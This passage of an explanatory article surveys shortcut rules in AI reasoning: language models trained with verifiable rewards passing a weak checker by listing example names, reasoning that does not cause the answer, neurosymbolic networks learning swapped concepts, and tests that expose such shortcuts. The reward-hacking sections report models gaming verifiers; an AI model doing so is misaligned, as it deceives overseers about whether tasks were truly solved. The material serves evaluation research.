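| "A train with car0 is eastbound" | Passes | Fails, because no train has car0 |

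New names are safer than shuffled old ones because randomly shuffling two trains' names would leave them unchanged half the time, and the list would still pass. The test needs only the model's answer, so researchers can use it on commercial models whose workings they cannot inspect.

### Which models listed, and when

Each model had one attempt at each task. The table counts a task as solved only if the rule still worked after the renaming. "Medium" covers levels 11 to 15 and "hard" covers levels 16 to 20, with 250 tasks in each group.

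| Model | RLVR | Medium tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Shortcuts in all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 77% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | Presumed | 74% | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | Presumed | 50% | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | Presumed | 26% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Presumed | 12% | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 11% | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 11% | 2% | 0 |
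| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 17% | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | Presumed not | 34% | 14% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 2% | 1% | 0 |

An extensional check would have ranked the models very differently on the hard tasks. GPT-5 Nano solved only 3% of these tasks but found shortcuts that would pass the check on another 74%, so it would have scored about 77%, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

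Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks. The models produced 41 on the ten easier levels and 459 on the ten harder ones (the paper's text gives 40 and 458). GPT-5 Nano produced most of them, but the other models showed the same pattern, with 4 on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones.

Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 Mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high (84 in the paper's text). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may spend extra computation on exploiting the verifier rather than on finding better rules. But the number of tasks GPT-5 Mini really solved also rose, from about 550 at low effort to about 795 at high effort, so most of the additional passes were genuine solutions.

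None of the eight models in the study that were trained without RLVR took any shortcuts. They had plenty of opportunity, since GPT-4o failed on 98% of the medium tasks. This suggests that RLVR is responsible for the shortcuts, but the comparison is not conclusive, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and models with and without RLVR may differ in other ways. Two of the models known to have had RLVR, OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3 7B, also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer period of RLVR than OLMo-3 32B, took 13.

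### One model, two verifiers

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the reward. They rewarded one copy for passing the extensional check and the other for passing the check with new names.

During the first run, the researchers also recorded how the model would have scored with the other verifier. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional score kept rising while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

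A simplified calculation helps to explain this result, and also why shortcuts are more common on hard tasks. Suppose a list always passes the extensional check, an honest attempt to find the rule succeeds with probability p, and the model writes a list with probability x. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is x + (1 − x)p. A list beats this average by

1 − [x + (1 − x)p] = (1 − x)(1 − p)

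Suppose the model writes a list 1% of the time. On an easy task with p = 0.99, a list scores only about 0.01 above the average, so training reinforces it only slightly. On a hard task with p = 0.1, the advantage is about 0.89, or 90 times as large. With the other verifier, a list gets no reward, so training never reinforces it. Training can reinforce lists only after the model has written one, which may be why the scores took 250 steps to separate.

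The experiment shows that a verifier that accepts lists can cause a model to write them, but not that RLVR always has this effect. OLMo-3 7B, which its developers had already trained with RLVR, wrote none. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one kind of task and that training might affect a larger model differently.

### What renaming misses

A rule can pass the renaming test and still be a shortcut in the wider sense, because the test leaves attributes unchanged. Suppose the intended rule is that eastbound trains have a red car, but in the examples every eastbound train also has a short car and no westbound train does. The rule "has a short car" then passes both checks, although it would fail on a new eastbound train whose cars are all long.

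A model could also list the eastbound trains by description instead of by name. It could write that a train is eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three green cars, or a yellow car with an open roof, with one description for each eastbound train. This rule passes whatever the trains are named, as long as no westbound train fits any of the descriptions. The small difference between the scores in the second training run therefore shows that the model did not learn to list names, but it could have learned to list descriptions. Testing the rules on labelled trains that the model had not seen would expose many rules of this kind, as would varying irrelevant attributes instead of names.

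### Rewards for the answer alone

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so a model's written reasoning can become vague or irrelevant without reducing the reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They trained small language models on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, with a separate training run for each.

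Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), reflects how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens (short pieces of text) and make the model answer at once. They record the probability pₖ that it gives the answer it reached with the full reasoning of T tokens, and compare this with the probability p_T when nothing is missing:

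CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(pₖ, p_T) for k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model is 90% sure of its answer from start to finish, its CIR is 0. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1 after four-fifths of the reasoning, the CIR is about 0.8.

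The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), reflects whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to use. The researchers delete the answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the other model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Training the Qwen2.5-3B model reduced CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote any reasoning. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task that required several changes to a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with few of the intermediate steps.

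Yu and colleagues suspected that the models did not need the reasoning on many of these tasks, so they trained new copies to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than copies that reasoned first. On the other tasks, they were about 18 points less accurate.

The results show that rewarding right answers does not by itself produce reasoning that a reader can rely on to find out which rule the model used. A low CIR does not prove that a model uses a shortcut rule, because it may carry out the intended steps without writing them down, and a high SR does not prove that it uses the intended rule, because a model can clearly describe an unintended one. Yu and colleagues trained only models with at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

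The problem was fairly easy to reduce. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. They then applied RLVR. With 64 reasoning examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR reached about 0.75. Final accuracy also tended to be higher with more examples.

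Another remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy. But the measure then becomes another verifier that a model could exploit. For example, a model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also removing paraphrases of the question before calculating SR, and the improvement remained.

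## Can the rule be right and the concepts wrong?

A readable rule can mislead if its words do not mean what they seem to mean. The Bongard solver's "circles", for example, left out any circles that touched. The same problem arises in neurosymbolic systems that receive the right rule from people and have to learn only what its words refer to. In these systems, a neural network predicts which concepts are in an input, such as a photograph, and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into a label. Training usually supplies the labels but not the concepts, because having people mark every concept in every image is expensive.

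A reasoning shortcut assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still obeys the rules and yields the right labels. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that the error shows only when another task reuses the concepts.

### Pedestrians and red lights

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem, gives an example from automated driving. A network reports whether an image from a dashboard camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian, a red light or both, and may otherwise go.

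Suppose the network has the two concepts the wrong way round, so that it reports a red light when there is a pedestrian and a pedestrian when there is a red light. Every decision is still right, because both concepts mean "stop". Now suppose an engineer puts the same network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Ambulance rule in an emergency |
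|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (right) | Stop (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stop (right) | Stop (right) |
| Neither | Neither | Go (right) | Go (right) |

Both rules are correct and the network behaves exactly as before, but the ambulance now drives at pedestrians and waits at red lights.

### Sixty ways to read four digits

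In another standard task, a network reads two handwritten digits, and the rule adds them. The training data give only the sum. Suppose there are two training examples, an image of a 4 with an image of a 5, labelled 9, and an image of a 3 with an image of a 2, labelled 5. Write r(4) for the value the network assigns to images of a 4, and so on. Training then requires only that

r(4) + r(5) = 9 and r(3) + r(2) = 5

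With values from 0 to 9, there are ten ways to satisfy the first equation and six to satisfy the second, so 60 assignments satisfy both. One of them maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 1 and 2 to 4.

A third example, 4 + 3 = 7, links the two equations. If r(4) is x, then r(5) must be 9 − x, r(3) must be 7 − x and r(2) must be x − 2. All four values are between 0 and 9 only if x is between 2 and 7, which leaves six assignments:

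| r(4) | r(5) | r(3) | r(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| **4** | **5** | **3** | **2** |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

From each row to the next, the values for 4 and 2 rise by one and the values for 5 and 3 fall by one. All three training sums pair a value that rises with one that falls, so the totals never change. The example 4 + 2 = 6 pairs the two values that rise, so its total changes from row to row. It requires x + (x − 2) = 6, so x must be 4, and only the intended assignment remains.

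The example 5 + 2 = 7 would not have ruled out any of the six rows, because it pairs a falling value with a rising one and all six satisfy it. A sum of two equal digits is especially informative. For example, 5 + 5 = 10 is enough to fix the value of 5.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues describe the problem in general terms with a map α from true concepts to learned ones. If g is the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) is the combination that the network reports. Let β be the rule that turns a combination into a label. The network gets every training label right if

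β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The intended map leaves every combination as it is. Every other map that satisfies the condition is a shortcut. After the first two digit sums, there are 59 shortcuts.

In the common designs that reason with probabilities, a count of zero means that any network that predicts every training label correctly must also have learned the intended concepts, at least for the combinations in the training data. A high count is harder to interpret, because it measures how many wrong maps the training data allow but not how likely training is to end in one of them.

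The driving example shows why perfect and exhaustive data may not help. Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop". The network can report any of these three in place of any other without changing a label, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts. A million correctly labelled images covering all four combinations would not rule out any of these shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the number of maps rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

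Four things determine the count: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the range of maps the network can learn.

Changing the rules helps if it separates combinations that used to share a label. For example, a rule that gave each of the four driving combinations its own label would leave no shortcuts. Adding training data helps if it includes new combinations, as with the digit sums.

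The training objective can include a penalty that doesn't depend on the labels, such as one for failing to redraw the input image accurately from the concepts alone. The network can't redraw the image well if it gives two different digits the same value, because that value doesn't determine which digit to draw. Of the 60 assignments that fit the first two sums, 36 give the four digits four different values, so this penalty would not rule them out.

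The maps a network can learn depend on its design. The calculations above assume that the network reads each digit separately and in the same way every time. A network that processes both images together could assign them any two digits that add up to the correct sum. The four sums 9, 5, 7 and 6 would then allow 10 × 6 × 8 × 7 = 3,360 maps, compared with only one for a network that reads each digit separately. A network that processes both images together could also swap the left and right digits without changing any sum.

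Even a separate reader does not always prevent shortcuts. If the rule is "exclusive or", which is true when two binary digits differ, the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right. With addition, however, a separate reader trained on all the pairs of digits has no shortcuts.

### How hard is it to check a task?

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat each task as a puzzle with constraints and ask whether it has exactly one solution. They proved three results about the difficulty of this question:

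- Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. One shortcut is enough to prove that a task is unsafe, and it is easy to verify, but to prove that a task is safe one has to rule out every alternative.
- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.
- Finding the smallest repair, meaning the fewest constraints from a given list that would remove all shortcuts, is NP-hard.

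No known method is fast on every task of these kinds, but many real tasks are much easier than the worst case.

Takemura and colleagues show that testing whether any two concepts can be swapped does not catch every case where the rules hold but the concepts are wrong. Suppose three outputs have the intended values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rules, but moving every value up by one gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies them.

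They therefore used a general-purpose logic solver to search for alternatives on eight benchmark tasks, stopping at 10,000. The search took about half a second or less on each. A repair program then removed shortcuts one at a time by fixing the meaning of a single output, much as an engineer might specify that a certain output means "red light". These are the results for six of the tasks:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts found | Shortcuts with one meaning per output | Meanings fixed in the repair |
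|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or of two digits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapes and colours (reduced version) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving, BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| Driving, SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Repair failed |

The fourth column counts only the shortcuts in which no two outputs share a meaning. On the task with even and odd digits, the one remaining shortcut must swap 1 and 5, because these digits occur only with each other.

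Checking was therefore quick, but the repairs varied widely. On BDD-OIA, the program had to fix all 21 meanings, so the rules did not spare the engineer from supplying any of them by hand. The failure on SDD-OIA is odd, because fixing all 21 meanings leaves only the intended solution by definition. It presumably reflects how the program ran rather than the task itself. The counts for the last three tasks are upper limits, because Takemura and colleagues represented each task by two to eight artificial examples, and a full training set would rule out more solutions.

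### Finding a shortcut in a trained network

Checking the task shows whether shortcuts are possible. The most direct way to find out whether a particular network has learned one is to have people label the concepts in some test images and compare their labels with the network's. A table showing how often the network reports each true concept as each of the others would reveal whether it had swapped pedestrians and red lights.

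Researchers also measure concept collapse, the extent to which a network uses too few of the available concepts. If there are ten digits and the network reports only three, its collapse is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. This measure misses a pure exchange, because a network that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 still uses both values. But an exchange is easier to correct after training, since someone who knows about it can rename the outputs. Renaming can't repair a collapse, because the network no longer distinguishes the concepts.

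Researchers can check for shortcuts without concept labels by training several networks on the same task and comparing the concepts they predict. If the networks all predict the correct task labels but different concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Labels and added tasks

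The most direct remedy is to label some concepts in the training data, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough. Each label for a digit has ten possible values, so one label can't distinguish 60 assignments, but two can. Once the network can recognize 4 and 3, the sums determine which images show a 5 and which show a 2.

This works because the network reads each digit separately. A flexible network that looks at the whole input may learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and the wrong ones for the rest, so in the worst case people have to label every combination. Language models that process images could supply cheaper labels, but Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that they can misidentify even basic concepts. If a system also has to learn the rules, the rule remains ambiguous even when all the concepts are right.

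Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. Suppose the digit network, still with its first two examples, also has to give the right answer when another rule compares or multiplies the digits:

| What the labels give | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

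Exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues write that the two together leave only the intended assignment. The comparison excludes these exchanges because it depends on the order of the digits. An added task is therefore useful if it distinguishes concepts that the original task treats alike, as the ambulance rule does with pedestrians and red lights.

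### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested a method that needs very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in space. The average position of the labelled images of a concept is that concept's prototype. The network then judges a new image by its distance from each prototype:

P(concept c | image) is proportional to exp(−d²)

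where d is the distance from the image to the prototype of c. If the squared distances to the prototypes of 3 and 5 are 1 and 3, and no other prototype is close, the probability of 3 is about 88%. Training still rewards right labels, but an image that looks like the labelled 3 now tends to count as a 3 even where another value would give the same sum.

One of their tasks was the even and odd digit task, which has dozens of shortcuts. The even pairs in its training data are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can read 0, 2 and 4 as one higher and 6 and 8 as one lower and still get all four sums right. The second task used patterns of shape and colour, and the third used real driving images from BDD-OIA.

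Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled one image per digit, one per combination of shape and colour, and 126 driving images. They added prototypes to several existing systems, including DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts, a measure that penalises both missed concepts and false reports and is 100% for a perfect network:

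| Version of DeepProbLog | Even and odd digits | Shapes and colours | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 4% | 25% | 8% |
| Network first trained on the labelled images | 55% | 91% | 5% |
| Prototypes from the labelled images | 96% | 94% | 16% |

For the first two tasks, the middle version also had more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images, such as rotated or shifted ones. On shapes and colours it did almost as well as the version with prototypes, so most of the improvement there came from having labels at all. On the digits, the prototypes made a large difference.

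On the driving images, the score doubled but remained very low, and its variation between runs was nearly as large as the score itself. Some concepts appear in few of these images, and the labels are unreliable. Annotators marked a pedestrian only when the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, so two similar images of people crossing a road can have different labels. This limits how good a prototype for "pedestrian" can be, because it is built from those labeled examples.

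The method also depends on labelled images of nearly every concept. On shapes and colours, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled image, and to 42% when two had none.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with easier or more familiar remedies on the digit task. DeepProbLog scored 7% with a penalty for failing to redraw the image and 1% with a reward for using all the digits about equally often. Labelling every 4 and every 9 also gave 1%. Combining these labels with the reward raised the score to 96%, as high as with prototypes. But in a system that uses the rules as a penalty during training, the same combination gave only 31%, while prototypes gave 98%. A remedy that works in one design may therefore fail in another. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) likewise concludes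 that how a system connects its rules to its network is critical.

### Ensembles that reveal the ambiguity

If nobody can remove the shortcuts, the system can at least flag doubtful concepts. Ordinary networks do this poorly. Marconato and colleagues report that neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned incorrectly.

A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for predicting different concepts while still getting the labels right. In the driving example, one network might classify a pedestrian as a pedestrian and another might classify it as a red light. Averaging their predictions gives each of these two concepts a probability of 50%. If all the networks make the same predictions about green lights, the average for that concept stays close to 0% or 100%. A user can then see that "green light" is probably reliable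 and the other two concepts are not.

A single network often can't represent this uncertainty, because many designs give each concept its own independent probability. If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 50%, independence implies a 25% chance that neither is present and the car should go. The ensemble avoids this because each member predicts one concept or the other, and therefore that the car should stop. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method achieves a similar effect with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on those before it.

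Ensembles do not correct the concepts, but people can use them to decide which concepts to label for correction. In experiments, labeling only the concepts on which the networks disagreed required fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary network's confidence.

### When the labels are all that matters

Marconato and colleagues point out that a reasoning shortcut does no harm if a user needs only accurate labels that comply with the rules. A car that always follows the ordinary driving rule stops in the right places even if it has swapped the concepts of pedestrian and red light. Labelling thousands of images to correct its concepts would then waste money.

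This defence works only if new inputs combine the concepts in the same ways as the training data, or in ways that the shortcut also handles. The driving shortcut meets this condition because it gives the right label for all four combinations. The digit shortcut that reads 4 as 3 and 3 as 1 fails it, because it gets 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 right but gives 4 + 3 = 4, even though the rule is still addition.

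The defence also fails when someone changes the rule, as with the ambulance, or reuses the concepts for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which a player has to collect a gem and a pickaxe, in either order, before going to a door. A system that confuses the two objects can play perfectly because it has to collect both anyway, but it will fetch the pickaxe if the next task requires only the gem.

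Explanations and safety proofs depend on the concepts from the start. A car that stops for a pedestrian but gives "red light" as the reason misinforms its user. Engineers might prove that a car always stops when its network labels something a pedestrian. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stops for people.

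## Which changes to the test expose a shortcut rule?

A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights passes every test of ordinary driving, but a test that uses the ambulance rule exposes the mistake. The tester can find it without looking inside the network, by changing the test and comparing the network's answers with those the intended rule would give.

The table applies five such tests to the train puzzles, where the intended rule is that an eastbound train has a red car. As before, "has a short car" is a shortcut, because in the examples every red car is short and all the other cars are long.

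| Test | Change to the trains | What a pass shows | Shortcuts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that should not matter | Rename the trains, or lengthen the red cars | The rule does not depend on names or length | Those that use a feature the tester left alone |
| Small change that should flip the answer | Repaint a train's only red car blue but keep it short | The rule responds to colour | Those that add a condition, such as "red and short" |
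| Family of tasks on one concept | Write new puzzles about colour, for example about two cars that match | The system can often work with colour | A different shortcut for each puzzle |
| Withheld information | Hide all the colours | The score falls to chance, so nothing else gives the answer away | Those that need the colours too |
| Comparison of rules that fit | Label a train whose red car is long | One of the two rules is wrong | Those that nobody has proposed |

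A change to the test may not expose a shortcut rule if the system can write a new rule afterward. The renaming test for trains applied the model's original rule to the renamed trains. If the model had written a new rule for the renamed trains, it could have listed the new names and passed.

### Swapping digits for symbols

An invariance test changes something irrelevant. In grid puzzles, the digits that stand for colours are an obvious thing to change. On the puzzle about the middle of a row, Claude's rule returned the second smallest colour code. If a tester gives the three colours new digits at random, the middle cell gets the second smallest digit in two of the six equally likely orders. One reassignment therefore misses the shortcut a third of the time, but three independent ones all miss it only 1 time in 27. The tester has to keep the same digit for any colour that the intended rule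 mentions, as in a puzzle where magenta cells turn black.

Beger and colleagues replaced the digits altogether. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and 3 an at sign. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in both forms, with the same prompt and medium reasoning effort, and ran each test twice:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
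| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The average fell by about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 points on ARC-AGI-2, while two runs with the same encoding never differed by more than 4 points. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They think GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits by training on ARC puzzles and may be using numerical shortcuts.

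*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that models know the usual encoding. It describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. This doesn't show that the model used a shortcut rule, since a familiar format might just make the intended rule easier to find.

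Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to read. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with an at sign and 33.0% with a question mark. The questions were the same, so a shortcut rule cannot explain the difference. The symbols given to GPT-5.2 included both characters, but it is a much newer model and may be less sensitive to them.

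Spacing can matter too, because it affects how a model divides text into tokens. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports that removing the spaces from text grids improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another, where the letters had merged into arbitrary chunks.

An older dispute about letter puzzles suggests how to separate these explanations. In 2023, Hodel and West's *Response* tested GPT-3 on analogies between strings of letters, some of them in a reordered alphabet. GPT-3 did worse on the puzzles with the reordered alphabet, and they also tested people to confirm that the puzzles were fair. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replied that such puzzles require counting through the new alphabet, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it scored about as well as people. *Evaluating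 the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used a simpler control, asking the models for the next or previous letter in the new alphabet.

A similar control for the grids would ask GPT-5.2 to copy a symbol grid or count the at signs in a row. Another would shuffle the digits 1 to 9 among the colours, keeping 0 for the black background. The characters would still be familiar, but the usual colour code would be wrong. If the score then fell as far as it did with symbols, familiarity with the code would be the likely cause. Without such controls, the experiment shows that GPT-5.2's score depends on an encoding that should be arbitrary, but not how many puzzles it had solved with numerical shortcuts.

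### Near misses

A system that gives the same answer to everything passes every invariance test, so testers also need small changes that should flip the answer. In the PotARCin study, Beger and colleagues asked models whether pairs of grids followed a puzzle's rule. They made plausible wrong pairs by, for example, recolouring one patch of a correct pair, deleting part of the program that carries out the rule, or using wrong answers that people had drawn.

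The human errors were generally the hardest to spot. On the ARC puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of them as correct and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 21%. On the 50 new puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71%. People's errors often come from a related but wrong reading of the puzzle, so they tend to occur where a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

To pass a set, a model had to judge all five pairs correctly. About 71% of the pairs were wrong, and a model that always answered "wrong" would have passed 16% of the sets for the new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19% of them, which is hardly evidence that it could tell right pairs from wrong ones.

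A model that accepts a wrong pair may be careless, or it may be consistently applying a shortcut. The pair is wrong only under the designer's rule, and another rule that fits all the demonstrations may allow it. One answer isn't enough to tell carelessness from a shortcut, but answers to several related near misses might be.

### Variations on a concept

The idea of testing a whole family of tasks predates recent language models. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) studied two neural networks, MRNet and SCL, that did well on RAVEN, a set of three-by-three figure puzzles. They trained both on 30,000 puzzles, then wrote 290 new ones by hand about two concepts from the training data, sameness and progression. Both networks solved an easy sameness puzzle, in which every attribute stays constant along each row, but failed a harder one,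 in which each inner figure has the same shape as the figure around it.

| Network | Ordinary test puzzles | Sameness | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Guessing among the eight candidates would score 12.5%, so the networks had learned something about both concepts, but less than their ordinary scores suggested. The flaw in RAVEN's answer options does not explain the networks' success, because both rate each candidate without comparing it to the others. But the new puzzles may have been harder for other reasons, and Odouard and Mitchell had not yet tested people on them.

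They also tested the program that came second in a 2020 ARC competition. They chose puzzles it had solved, worked out which concept a person would have used to solve each one, and created variations on that concept. In one original puzzle, the solver had to identify the colour of the topmost stripe. In the variations, the solver had to extract the topmost object or move an object below a stripe. The program solved 4 of the 14 variations on "top and bottom" and 1 of the 12 on "boundary". These samples are so small that the results are only illustrative.

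Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, extended the method to ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They made the puzzles by hand and kept them easy for people, so that a failure would reveal more about the concept than about general difficulty. Every solver had three guesses per test grid. These are the average scores over the 16 concepts:

| Solver | Average score | Lowest concept | Highest concept |
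|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% | 97% |
| Competition winner | 51% | 23% | 77% |
| Competition runner-up | 28% | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 3% | 33% |

People's score is higher than the 73% in the later comparison with o3 because the 73% counts only their first guess. The researchers had also excluded 67 of the 482 participants, mostly for giving empty or nonsensical explanations.

The families revealed a difference between the two programs that was not visible in the competition, where they scored 21% and 19%. They also showed where a program was weak, since the runner-up scored 57% on puzzles about top and bottom in a flat picture but only 3% on those where one shape lay on top of another.

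Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their puzzles are ambiguous and that a few others can be solved by copying the input, but they argue that shortcuts are very unlikely to solve most of the puzzles about a concept. Later results for o3 partly support this. Its two lowest scores with text and Python, 47% and 53%, were for removing noise and for shapes on top of one another, the two concepts where the models used shortcuts most. But o3 matched people overall while often stating unintended rules. A solver starts afresh on each puzzle, so it can solve many of them by using a different shortcut each time.

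### Hiding what the rule needs

Hu and colleagues showed a network the candidate answers to RAVEN puzzles without the puzzles. Its high score proved that the answer options allowed a shortcut. It did not prove that every successful system used that shortcut, and MRNet and SCL succeeded without it.

To test a particular system, the tester has to withhold the information from it. For a grid puzzle, this could mean showing a language model the test grid without the demonstrations. If the model still returned the right grid, it must be remembering the puzzle, guessing, or relying on a default such as copying the input. This test would not catch Claude's rule about the second smallest code, because Claude needed the demonstrations to find it.

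### Making rival rules disagree

Some systems, such as the Bongard solver, produce a list of rules that all fit. The tester can then look for an input on which the rules disagree. For problem #27, an image with three outline circles and one solid triangle works, because only Bongard's rule puts it on the right.

A well-chosen input can eliminate many rules at once. If eight rules remain and each new input splits them in half, three labels leave one. But somebody has to supply those labels, and the intended rule may not be among the eight. Agreement between the rules is also weak evidence that they are correct if they all rely on the same faulty image processing.

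### Moving the threshold, the scale and the picture

When a rule depends on preprocessing, the tester can keep the rule fixed and vary the preprocessing. A threshold sweep repeats the extensional check with a range of cut-offs. For the invented example in which dots count as aligned if they deviate from a line by less than 5 pixels, it gives these results:

| Cut-off (pixels) | Left images with aligned dots | Right images with aligned dots | Does the rule separate the sides? |
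|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No |
| 4.8 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No |
| 5.0 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 5.2 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | No |
| 5.5 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | No |

The rule works only with cut-offs between 4.9 and 5.1. By contrast, in problem #2, any cut-off between 244 and 1,348 pixels separates the small figures from the large ones that Foundalis's program measured. The highest cut-off that works there is more than five times the lowest.

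Redrawing the images at another resolution is a useful second check. At twice the width and height, the deviations in the alignment example double to between 9.2 and 10.8 pixels. With the cut-off still at 5 pixels, the program no longer counts the dots in any image as aligned, and the rule fails. If the cut-off is instead a share of the image's width, it grows with the image and the rule still works, so only the sweep would expose the shortcut.

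Shifting the figures exposes rules that depend on position. In problem #48, moving all the figures in one left-hand image upwards would break the unintended rule about low holes but not Bongard's intended rule. Each image needs a different shift, because moving all twelve by the same amount would leave every comparison between them unchanged. The figures must also stay inside the frame, and the test is invalid if the concept is about position in the picture.

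The solver should keep the same rule after each change, since a new search might find another accidental rule that fits. A failure shows that the rule is fragile, but its concept may still be right. In problem #66, even the rule closest to Bongard's relied on touching circles merging into one object. At a higher resolution, two circles that barely touch might separate and make the rule fail. A shortcut can also pass the test. In the toy example of stars and moons, the moons were smaller, so a rule that counted white pixels could survive a wide range of changes.

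### How many test items rule out luck?

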